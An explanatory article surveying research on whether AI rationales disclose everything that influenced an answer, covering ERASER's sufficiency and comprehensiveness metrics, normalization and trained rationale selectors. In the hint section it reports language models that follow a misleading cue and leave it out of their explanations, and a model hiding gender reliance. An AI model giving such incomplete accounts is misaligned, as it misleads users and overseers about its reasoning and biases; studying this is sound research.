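# Training AI explanations to disclose everything that influenced an answer

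## Why a rationale can be sufficient and convincing yet leave things out

A rationale is the reason a machine-learning model gives for an answer. Large language models often write one alongside a reply, and well before that, researchers were training text classifiers (models that sort texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative") to produce them. A rationale that omits something the answer depended on can mislead readers about why the model answered as it did, even if everything in the rationale is true.

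A rationale can be a highlight, which consists of words or sentences selected from the input, or a written explanation, which the model gives in its own words before or after the answer. The reasoning a language model writes out before answering is called its chain of thought. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) illustrates both forms of rationale with two contradictory sentences, one in which a white race dog runs on the track and one in which it runs around his yard. A highlight can only mark words in these sentences, while the written explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", adds the common knowledge that makes them contradictory. Some labels depend on something being absent from the input, which leaves nothing to highlight. For example, a comment counts as harmless because it contains no insult.

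*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) lists several groups who use a model's explanations: developers who want to debug the model, researchers who want to extend it, companies that must check it against regulations, and end users who need to know whether they can rely on it. A doctor, for example, can better judge when to doubt a computer's diagnosis after seeing which symptoms supported it. All of these people use the rationale to infer something about the model that they cannot observe directly, and an omission makes that inference unreliable. Attention weights, for instance, are numbers inside the network that people often read as a measure of each word's importance. The paper describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put almost no attention weight on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender. Anyone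 who checked the model by its attention weights would have thought it was unbiased.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately a rationale reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, from plausibility, which is how convincing the rationale is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale, and takes the rationale for the model's real reasoning. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no rationale.

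It is easy to construct an explanation that is plausible or faithful but not both. Lyu and colleagues give the example of printing out all of a model's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. Or one could ask readers how they would decide and present their answer as the model's reason, which would sound plausible to them but not be based on how the model decided. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes keeping an explanation fixed while replacing the system behind it with one that decides differently. The explanation is as plausible as before because its wording hasn't changed, but it is no longer faithful.

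Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. People who could tell whether a rationale matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the rationale. Checking whether people work better with the rationales than without them doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, because the nicer-looking ones accompany right answers, but none of the highlights would accurately describe the model's reasoning.

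They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property. A rationale approximates a much larger computation, so it must lose information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Omissions are also a matter of degree. No readable rationale mentions everything, so an omission matters if the missing part would have changed what the reader believes about the model.

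### Sufficient and complete

A rationale is sufficient to the degree that it supports the same answer without the rest of the input. It is complete if it includes everything that influenced the answer.

Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive whenever it contains "superb" or "great". Given the review "The acting is superb and the photography is great," it highlights only "superb" as its rationale. The highlight is sufficient, because the classifier would still label the review positive if that were its only word. It is also plausible, because most people would have picked the same word. But a reader who sees only "superb" will expect the label to change if that word is removed. It will not, because "great" is also enough for a positive label.

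Testing the words one at a time does not reveal this. A common way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how far the classifier's confidence falls, where confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. If only "superb" is deleted, "great" keeps the confidence high, and vice versa, so neither word appears to matter. Confidence falls only when both are deleted, which shows that the label depends on them.

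The same thing happens with real comments and trained models. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested human-marked rationales on classifiers. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, and the annotator had marked only one. The model was as confident of a personal attack from that insult alone as from the whole comment. When that insult was removed from the comment, the model's confidence fell by only 0.001.

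The usual criteria for a good highlight encourage this kind of omission. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, early work on training models to select rationales required them to be short and sufficient, and the requirement that they contain all the supporting evidence came later. A method that looks for the shortest sufficient highlight will drop "great" because "superb" makes it unnecessary. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a toy model scores a review 0.7 if it contains "nice" and 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the smallest set of words that preserves the score is "nice" alone. The paper also considers the Shapley value, which averages a word's contribution over all the combinations of other words it could join. This gives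 "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, so both words now appear, but the reader cannot tell from these numbers how the two influences combine, including whether the score required both words or only one.

Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that a highlight doesn't have to be complete. If "great" occurs twice in a review, they say, marking one occurrence is a valid justification of the label, and researchers ask for both mainly because that makes faithfulness measurable. This seems right if the reader wants a reason why the label fits the text, but it is less convincing if the reader wants to know what the model would do with a slightly different text. The omission matters little in a film review, but it can matter a lot in a loan decision. If an applicant's income and sex are each enough for the model to refuse a loan, a highlight on income alone hides the fact that the model discriminates by sex.

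So a rationale can be plausible and sufficient without being complete. It can also be sufficient without being plausible, as Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They gave a question-answering model a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", then repeatedly deleted the least important word of the question for as long as the answer stayed the same. When only "did" was left, the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. People could no longer answer most questions that had been shortened this way.

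A plausible rationale can also fail to be sufficient. In another of Carton and colleagues' examples, a model checked the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, and the human annotator had left the album's title out of the marked evidence. This rationale scored 0.005 on a scale where 1 means that the model is as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text.

A complete rationale need not be convincing or sufficient. The printout of all the parameters leaves nothing out but convinces nobody, and the explanation "the words 'superb' and 'dull' decided it" may name everything that influenced the verdict on a mixed review without letting a reader work out what the verdict was. For highlighted text, completeness and sufficiency are closer, at least in principle, because if the unmarked words had no effect, the marked words alone should give the same answer. But Carton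 and colleagues report a pair of sentences, one about a man who sits on a couch and one about a man laying down on it, where removing the words that people had marked eliminated nearly all the model's confidence, yet those words alone did not restore it. They attribute this to the model, which had not learned the rule that the annotators took for granted. In *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned both checks into scores that later work adopted.

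### An answer that follows a hint

Written explanations also leave things out, and the omission is often worse. Suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Someone then adds the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" at the top, and the model answers C, with a paragraph on the merits of C that doesn't mention the professor. The hint's wording comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which examines a popular family of tests that add such a cue and check whether the explanation mentions it.

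The paragraph may well be plausible, and it is sufficient in the sense that a reader who saw nothing else would choose C. In the film review, "superb" would have produced the verdict on its own, but here the model answered B before anyone mentioned a professor, even though C had the same merits then. The explanation omits the mention of the professor, which changed the model's answer.

This happens often. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for telltale keywords in 10,506 cases where models gave the answer that a misleading hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the keywords appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither.

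It is harder to establish why the hint drops out. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that the hint may slightly bias many sentences of the reasoning, so there may be no single step where the model takes the professor's word for it. Zaman and Srivastava make the related argument that a language model's computation spreads over so many components that a few sentences cannot capture all of it. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the hint may have changed the reasoning, and the reasoning as written may then have produced the answer. This distinction is fair, and it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees of faithfulness. But it does not help someone who reads the explanation to find out whether the model defers to professors, since they end up with a wrong belief whether the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful.

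A written explanation can be informative on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. It did for every model in the study, and for the best of them the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. But in one case, a model explained a driving decision without mentioning gender, then chose to swerve, contrary to its stated reasons, when the questioner swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

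### Training for completeness

Developers can try to train a model to omit less from its rationales. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the model's training on inputs paired with the outputs they want, adjusting its parameters to make those outputs more probable. Jacovi and Goldberg's point makes this difficult for rationales. Nobody can write out the faithful rationale for a model's answer, so examples written by people mostly teach the model what people find plausible.

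Reinforcement learning does not need example outputs for the model to copy. The model produces an output, a program or another model gives it a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Young notes that a reward based only on whether the final answer is correct does not directly encourage accurate reasoning. Anyone who wants fuller explanations therefore has to reward them specifically. Preference optimization instead uses pairs of outputs. Someone marks one output in each pair as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other.

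Whichever method developers choose, they need a measurable stand-in for completeness to select the examples, compute the reward or decide which of two explanations is better. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset where systems must also select the sentences that support their answer. The leaderboard ranked systems by how well their answers and selected sentences matched those marked by people. The researchers had crowdworkers rate ten of the submitted systems, then compared the ratings with the official scores over successive twelve-month windows. The two were moderately correlated among earlier submissions, but the correlation weakened among later ones and in places turned negative. This is the direction Goodhart's law predicts,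 though ten systems are too few to prove much and other things changed over those years.

Training that rewards completeness could lead a model to disclose more of what drives its answers, or it could just teach the model to satisfy the test. In the film review example, a classifier rewarded for completeness might start to highlight "great" as well as "superb", which is what its developers want, or it might learn to highlight nearly every word. In the professor example, a language model rewarded for mentioning hints might begin to report the ones that swayed it, or it might mention any professor in the prompt, whether or not the professor made a difference. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will end up training models to mention hints at the expense of giving a faithful account of the decision.

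## Measuring how much a highlighted rationale covers

The usual proxy measures for the completeness of a highlighted rationale come from the ERASER benchmark. Before its release, researchers building models that highlight their reasons used different datasets and metrics, so their methods were hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets into one format, in which every example has a label and a rationale that people marked as supporting it. They hoped to repeat the success of GLUE, a shared set of language tests that had sped up work on general language models.

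| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length (tokens) | Do the human rationales mark all the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | In part of the test set |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | In part of the test set |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | In the test set |
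| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | More or less |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | More or less |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | More or less |

The last column matters because annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the label. For three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence, including medical professionals who spent about half an hour on each trial report. In the validation data, the original rationales cover 1.4% of a trial report and the exhaustive ones cover 4.5%. For film reviews, the share rises from 7.5% to 19.1%, though partly because annotators marked longer passages.

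### The two scores

ERASER's two faithfulness scores compare the model's confidence on the full input with its confidence on a shortened one. Both scores use the model's confidence in the label it chose for the full input, even if it would choose another label for the shortened one.

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence on the complement

sufficiency = confidence on the full input − confidence on the rationale alone

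The complement is the text that remains once the rationale is removed. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model became much less confident in its answer without the rationale. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the model lost little confidence when it had only the rationale. Both scores need a rationale that can be cut out of the input, so they don't suit written explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also notes this limit.

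This example uses the review "The acting is superb and the photography is great" again, with invented numbers. The classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.95 on the full review, 0.93 on "superb" alone and 0.94 on "superb" and "great" together. It is 0.90 with only "superb" removed and 0.40 with both words removed. An empty review also gets 0.40.

| Highlight | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
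|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| "superb", "great" | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
| The whole review | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |

Sufficiency hardly distinguishes the one-word highlight from the two-word one, but comprehensiveness rises from 0.05 to 0.55 when the highlight includes "great".

Sufficiency tests the claim that "superb" is enough for a positive label, and comprehensiveness tests the claim that the label depends on it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that the two scores can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders. They argue that a highlight can be read as either claim, so evaluators have to choose one and justify the choice by how people will use the highlight. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must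 send to a rejected applicant. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the notice may not omit any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. In the earlier loan example, a notice that named only income could pass a sufficiency test but would break this rule.

### A warning about signs

Later papers often reverse the sufficiency score so that higher is better. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) subtract the confidences in the opposite order. Carton and colleagues subtract the loss of confidence from 1, treating any gain as a loss of zero. The highlight "superb" therefore has a sufficiency of 0.02 in ERASER, −0.02 in Hsia and colleagues' version and 0.98 in Carton and colleagues', all for the same good result. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey that calls the two metrics "widely adopted", keeps ERASER's signs.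 Hsia and colleagues also show that a developer can inflate both scores without changing the highlights.

A reader who assumes the wrong convention can draw the opposite conclusion. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi et al., 2026) tests a language-model system that predicts how a child's diabetes will develop and cites the values in the medical record behind each prediction. The paper reports a mean sufficiency of 0.95, which means that the cited values alone almost reproduce the prediction. Under ERASER's convention, the same score would be very poor.

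The researchers' comprehensiveness figures, 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1, measure the effect of removing one citation at a time. They understate how much the citations matter to the prediction, because many values in the record support each other, as the words "superb" and "great" would in a review. Masking the most important citation moved the prediction by 0.11, and masking the top ten together moved it by 0.32. Masking ten random values moved it by only 0.065.

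### Controlling for length

In the table above, highlighting the whole review gives a perfect sufficiency score and as much comprehensiveness as the two-word highlight. This is true of any text, because when the rationale is the full input, the confidence on the rationale alone equals the confidence on the full input, and the complement is empty. A model that highlights everything therefore gets the best possible score, or close to it, even though its highlights give the reader no information. The scores are meaningful only if the highlights have a fixed length or longer highlights are penalized.

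Many explanation methods give each word an importance score instead of selecting words. DeYoung and colleagues turn these scores into a highlight by taking the highest-scoring words, as many as human rationales contain on average in that dataset. This makes the methods comparable, but the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. They therefore also compute each faithfulness score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, which they call the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

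Averaging comprehensiveness over highlights of different lengths favours rankings that put all the important words near the top. In the film review, a method that ranks "superb" first and "great" second gets a comprehensiveness of 0.05 with one word highlighted and 0.55 with two, an average of 0.30. A method that ranks "superb" first and "acting" second averages only 0.05, assuming that "acting" has no effect.

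Papers also differ in which rationale lengths they average over and how they measure confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones, and measures confidence as the logarithm of the probability. With the logarithm, removing both words from the review lowers confidence by 0.86 rather than 0.55, and a large enough fall in probability can push the score above 1. Scores from two papers are rarely comparable unless these choices match.

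Even with identical settings, the best attainable score depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Normalized AOPC* with toy models that have four inputs. They remove the inputs one by one and average the fall in output. In one model, either input of a pair is enough to produce the pair's effect, as with "superb" or "great". In another, both must be present. The best possible ranking of the inputs earns a comprehensiveness of 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. So a model with redundant evidence gets a lower score even when the explanation ranks its inputs as well as possible.

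The same thing happens with trained models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that 0 is the worst possible ranking of the words and 1 is the best. Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order of removing the words, so they use an approximate search for longer texts. The rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful but seldom changed which explanation method looked best for a given model.

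Rescaling matters for anyone who trains a model to give fuller highlights, because training changes the model. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling even when comparing models that differ only in the random seed used in training. Without rescaling, a higher comprehensiveness score may just mean that the trained model relies on fewer words, which could be a useful change but isn't the same as disclosing more.

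### Agreement with human rationales

ERASER measures plausibility separately, by comparing the model's highlights with the ones people marked. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's highlighted tokens that people also marked, and recall, the share of the human-marked tokens that the model also highlighted. It is low if either is low. If an annotator marked only "superb" in the film review, the highlight "superb" has a token F1 of 1. Adding "great" lowers precision to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, although the longer highlight is a more complete account of what influenced the classifier.

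The overlap score, IOU F1, compares whole passages and gives credit for inexact matches. It divides the number of tokens that two passages share by the number that appear in either, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If the annotator marked "The acting is superb" and the model marked "acting is superb", the passages share three of four tokens, so they match. For methods that give importance scores, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes how precision and recall change as the cut-off for the highlight moves. AUPRC is high if the words that people marked tend to get the highest scores.

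DeYoung and colleagues' results show why they treated plausibility and faithfulness separately. They compared attention weights with LIME, a method that changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Attention had the highest AUPRC, the measure of agreement with people, on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On the film reviews, attention had an AUPRC of 0.417 and a comprehensiveness of 0.129, while LIME had 0.280 and 0.187. On FEVER, attention was hardly better than a random ranking of the words, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 and the same sufficiency.

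### How human rationales score

Human rationales should score well on faithfulness if they are to serve as the standard. Carton and colleagues tested this on four ERASER datasets and two others, SST (short film-review snippets) and WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments with personal attacks marked). On each dataset they trained two simple statistical classifiers (logistic regression and random forests), an older kind of neural network (an LSTM), and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that was the most accurate of the four. They then computed the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human rationales for each model, on scales where 1 is best.

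The human rationales often did poorly. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only between 0.3 and 0.5, so the model typically kept much of its confidence after losing every word that people had marked. Comprehensiveness was far lower for the simple classifiers. However, on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, even though RoBERTa was more accurate.

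RoBERTa's accuracy did not always fall when its confidence did. Human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.77 on e-SNLI, and accuracy fell considerably when the model saw only the marked text. On MultiRC they had a sufficiency of 0.85, but accuracy rose. Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the rationales alone, which improved its accuracy on such text in four of the six datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI. Some of the sufficiency scores were therefore probably low because the model had not been trained on such shortened texts, rather than because the annotators missed evidence.

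### What the model does with an empty input

Other odd scores came from the models' default answers. In WikiAttack, annotators highlight nothing in a harmless comment, and RoBERTa had learned to answer "no attack" by default, even for an empty input. As a result, the empty human rationale for the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." got a nearly perfect sufficiency score of 0.971, but 0 for comprehensiveness.

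Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, which is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence on an empty one. No rationale should do much worse on sufficiency than an empty one, or much better on comprehensiveness than one that covers the whole text, so they use the null difference to set the scale. In terms of ERASER's original scores, their normalization amounts to this:

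normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

normalized sufficiency = 1 − (sufficiency ÷ null difference)

Both results are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the film review, the null difference is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The highlight "superb" has a normalized sufficiency of 0.96 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.09. The two-word highlight has a normalized sufficiency of 0.98 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 1.

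After normalization, the rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than an empty input. It also removed a difference in FEVER, where deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. A similar difference between labels remained in the film reviews and MultiRC, so the models' defaults do not explain all such differences.

Normalization has its own weakness, because dividing by a small null difference inflates the score. Logistic regression on SST rarely gave its chosen label a probability above 0.7, so emptying the input lowered that probability only slightly, and the human rationales got very high normalized scores. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. If two models have similar scores, when a developer stops training could determine which one looks more faithful.

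Neither normalized score penalizes padding, so Carton and colleagues also delete increasing numbers of random words from the rationale and measure how fast the scores fall. If sufficiency falls slowly but comprehensiveness falls fast, the rationale contains redundant evidence. For example, removing "great" from the two-word highlight barely affects its sufficiency but cuts its comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.05. If both scores fall slowly, much of the rationale is irrelevant. Human rationales in the film reviews, SST and WikiAttack were mostly redundant, while those in e-SNLI and MultiRC seemed to contain words or sentences that are useful only together.

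### Human rationales as the standard

Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard". A poor score can mean that the annotator left something out, as with the second insult in the Wikipedia comment, or that the model bases its decisions on different evidence than people do. In either case, training a model to copy the human highlight mainly teaches it to give plausible explanations. Even on ERASER's exhaustively marked test sets, recall measures how much of the evidence in the text a highlight includes, and the model may have used different evidence.

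Annotators also disagree about how much to mark. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, computed the sufficiency of human rationales on six datasets with four language models. For a set of hateful and offensive posts with several annotators each, they compared the words that at least one annotator had marked with the words that all had marked. The larger selection had better sufficiency with all four models. Length may partly explain this, since a longer highlight leaves out less of the text.

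Kamp and colleagues also found that some models were more often right on texts where the rationale alone was least sufficient, the opposite of what they had expected. They conclude that the score mostly reflects what the surrounding text contributes, and propose calling it "contextual impact". However, part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. They measure confidence in the correct label rather than the label the model chose. That confidence can fall far only if it started high, which usually means the model was right. Still, their results are a reason not to use sufficiency alone to decide which human rationales are worth training on.

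A highlight can also score well without convincing a human reader. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and applied a method that searches for short highlights that are both sufficient and comprehensive. The resulting highlights reached a normalized sufficiency of 0.61 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random scores. A legal expert read only the highlights from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. In seven cases, the expert judged that the highlights neither supported that finding nor gave enough information to reach it. Many of the highlights were fragments such as "stated that, based".

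This does not show that the highlights were unfaithful, since the classifier may have relied on such fragments. But the high scores are also hard to interpret, because the method highlighted more text than another legal expert did: 5,183 tokens across the ten cases, compared with 3,959. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of the text and retrained the classifier each time, the method no longer ranked first.

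### What ERASER's authors claimed

DeYoung and colleagues called their metrics "initial" and "simple", wrote that how best to measure faithfulness was "an open question", and hoped that others would find better measures. They released the test data partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled. They also preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to rank models by any one number.

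*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) adds token F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness, then subtracts sufficiency, to get one overall performance score. If the annotator marked only "superb" in the film review, a highlight of that word alone scores 1 + 1 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 2.03, while a highlight of both words scores 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.55 − 0.01 = 1.88. The total is therefore higher for the rationale that omits half of what the classifier relied on.

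## Training a model to highlight all the evidence it uses

One way to make a highlight faithful is to build the model so that its answer can depend on nothing else. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did this with two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words. A predictor then receives only those words and gives the answer. (The paper calls the two networks the generator and the encoder.) Nobody shows the selector any human rationales. It learns alongside the predictor, from ordinary labelled texts, by minimizing this cost:

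cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of switches between selected and unselected text

The first term is low if the predictor gets the rating right from the highlight. The second penalizes length, and the third penalizes scattered selections, since each separate fragment adds a switch where it begins and another where it ends. Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Because a word is either in the highlight or not, the usual gradient cannot flow back from the predictor to the selector. Instead, the selector gives each word a probability of being selected. Training samples a few highlights and makes those with lower loss more likely, as in reinforcement learning.

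The main test used beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. When the model highlighted 14% of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96% of the highlighted words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% for the words with the highest attention weights and 38% for a simpler classifier. These figures measure precision, so a selector that picked only one word from the right sentence would score 100%.

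The training loss doesn't depend on the words outside the highlight, so it rewards sufficiency and brevity but not completeness. In the film review example, suppose that "positive" counts as a rating of 1 and the predictor's output equals the classifier's confidence. Adding "great" to the highlight "superb" then raises the output from 0.93 to 0.94, which lowers the squared error by 0.0013, from 0.0049 to 0.0036. With λ₁ at 0.0004, the penalty is 0.0004 for the extra word and 0.0016 for its two switches. These penalties total 0.0020, which is more than the reduction in error, so training teaches the selector to leave "great" out.

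A word that the predictor never receives can still affect its answer, because the selector reads the whole text and any word in it can influence which words the predictor gets.

### When the highlight becomes a code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes the worst case, which it calls degeneration. Suppose the selector highlights the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then infer the label from the word's position. Highlighting a comma in negative texts and a full stop in positive ones would work equally well. In both cases the highlight is as short as possible and sufficient to predict the label, but it doesn't show a reader why the text is positive or negative.

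Yu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Lei and colleagues' design on short descriptions of how beers look, with penalties for highlights that covered more than 20% of the words or had more than three fragments. One positive review praised a "huge tan" head and "thick lacing", but the selector highlighted only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews open with the colour, so they suspect that some colours had come to stand for "positive" and others for "negative". The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. This evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may prefer some colours.

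*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) makes a more general objection. A powerful enough selector can work out the answer itself and encode it in the highlight. The reasoning then happens inside the selector, and the highlight does not explain it. The paper adds that a developer could train a selector to imitate a hidden classifier followed by an encoder, and the result would look like an ordinary selector and predictor. To rule this out, someone would have to interpret the selector, which is the problem the highlight was meant to solve.

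### A third player that reads the complement

Yu and colleagues' remedy starts from a condition on the text that the selector leaves out:

H(label | complement) ≥ H(label | rationale) + h

H is entropy, which here measures how uncertain the label remains given that part of the text, and h is a margin the developer chooses. A coded highlight violates the condition because the complement still contains all the real evidence, which makes the label easy to guess.

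To enforce the condition, they add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector's loss becomes:

selector's loss = predictor's loss + λ × max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0) + penalties for length and fragmentation

The middle term is the margin loss, which falls to zero once the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least h. The length penalty also differs from Lei and colleagues' because it applies only above a fixed budget, so adding "great" to the highlight adds no penalty if the highlight stays within that budget.

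A training step goes as follows:

1. The selector samples a highlight, which also determines the complement.
2. The predictor guesses the label from the highlight and the complement predictor guesses it from the complement. Each network's update makes it more accurate.
3. The selector updates by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative of its loss, with the two predictors' accuracies standing in for their losses to keep the reward within bounds.

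If the selector highlights only "superb", the complement predictor still receives "great" and gets the label right, which lowers the selector's reward. If it highlights both words, the complement predictor has to guess. Suppose that over many reviews the predictor is 90% accurate, the complement predictor is 85% accurate, and h is 0.2. The margin loss is 0.85 − 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.15, and it reaches zero when the complement predictor's accuracy falls to 70%.

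Yu and colleagues prove that, if the predictors are powerful enough, a highlight minimizes the selector's loss when it is sufficient, is compact and meets the condition on the complement. The proof does not show that training will find such a highlight, and none exists if the evidence takes up more words than the budget allows.

They also tried a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words based on that label. This improves accuracy but makes coding easier, because the selector already has the label it might encode. The table gives the accuracy of predictions from the highlight and from the complement on two tasks: judging short descriptions of a beer's appearance, and classifying the relation between two things named in a sentence. The highlights averaged eight words in the beer task and six in the relation task.

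| Selector | Beer, from highlight | Beer, from complement | Relations, from highlight | Relations, from complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| The same, with a complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Label-first selector | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| The same, with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

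The complement predictor made a large difference to the label-first selector and a small one to the original design. Even the best beer highlights missed a lot of evidence. The right label could still be predicted from the complement 73% of the time, compared with 51% when the complement was empty. On a third task, finding similar questions in a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, the complement was about as useful as the highlight (48.4 against 48.6 on a scale of retrieval quality from 0 to 100). Yu and colleagues think this is partly because the questions contained too many informative words to fit in the highlight.

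Two other results, which do not depend on the networks' own scores, show modest gains in how much of the evidence the highlights cover. With highlights of 20% of the words in full beer reviews, adding the complement predictor to the original design raised the share of human-marked text it recovered from 80% to 85%. Yu and colleagues also gave two people only the unselected words and asked them to guess the sentiment. The two people were right 63.5% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 58% of the time for the label-first selector with a complement predictor. They also said more often for the second design that they lacked the evidence to judge (54% against 43.5%).

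### Patterns that the selector creates

The complement predictor checks that the highlight contains the evidence, but not that the predictor uses that evidence. A highlight could contain "superb", "great" and a full stop, and the predictor could still base its prediction on the full stop.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) examines how a predictor comes to rely on such tokens. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, a full stop in the snippet becomes evidence that the review is positive. The predictor learns this pattern and the selector lowers its loss by repeating it, so a chance imbalance becomes a code for the label. This can happen even if the dataset contains no misleading correlations, so cleaning the data does not prevent it.

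Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review in reasonably connected pieces, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these snippets still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets, so they held little real evidence. The first predictor had probably memorized accidental patterns in its training snippets, because it did much worse on new reviews. The experiment therefore shows how easily a predictor picks up meaningless patterns, but it doesn't measure how often a selector turns them into a lasting code.

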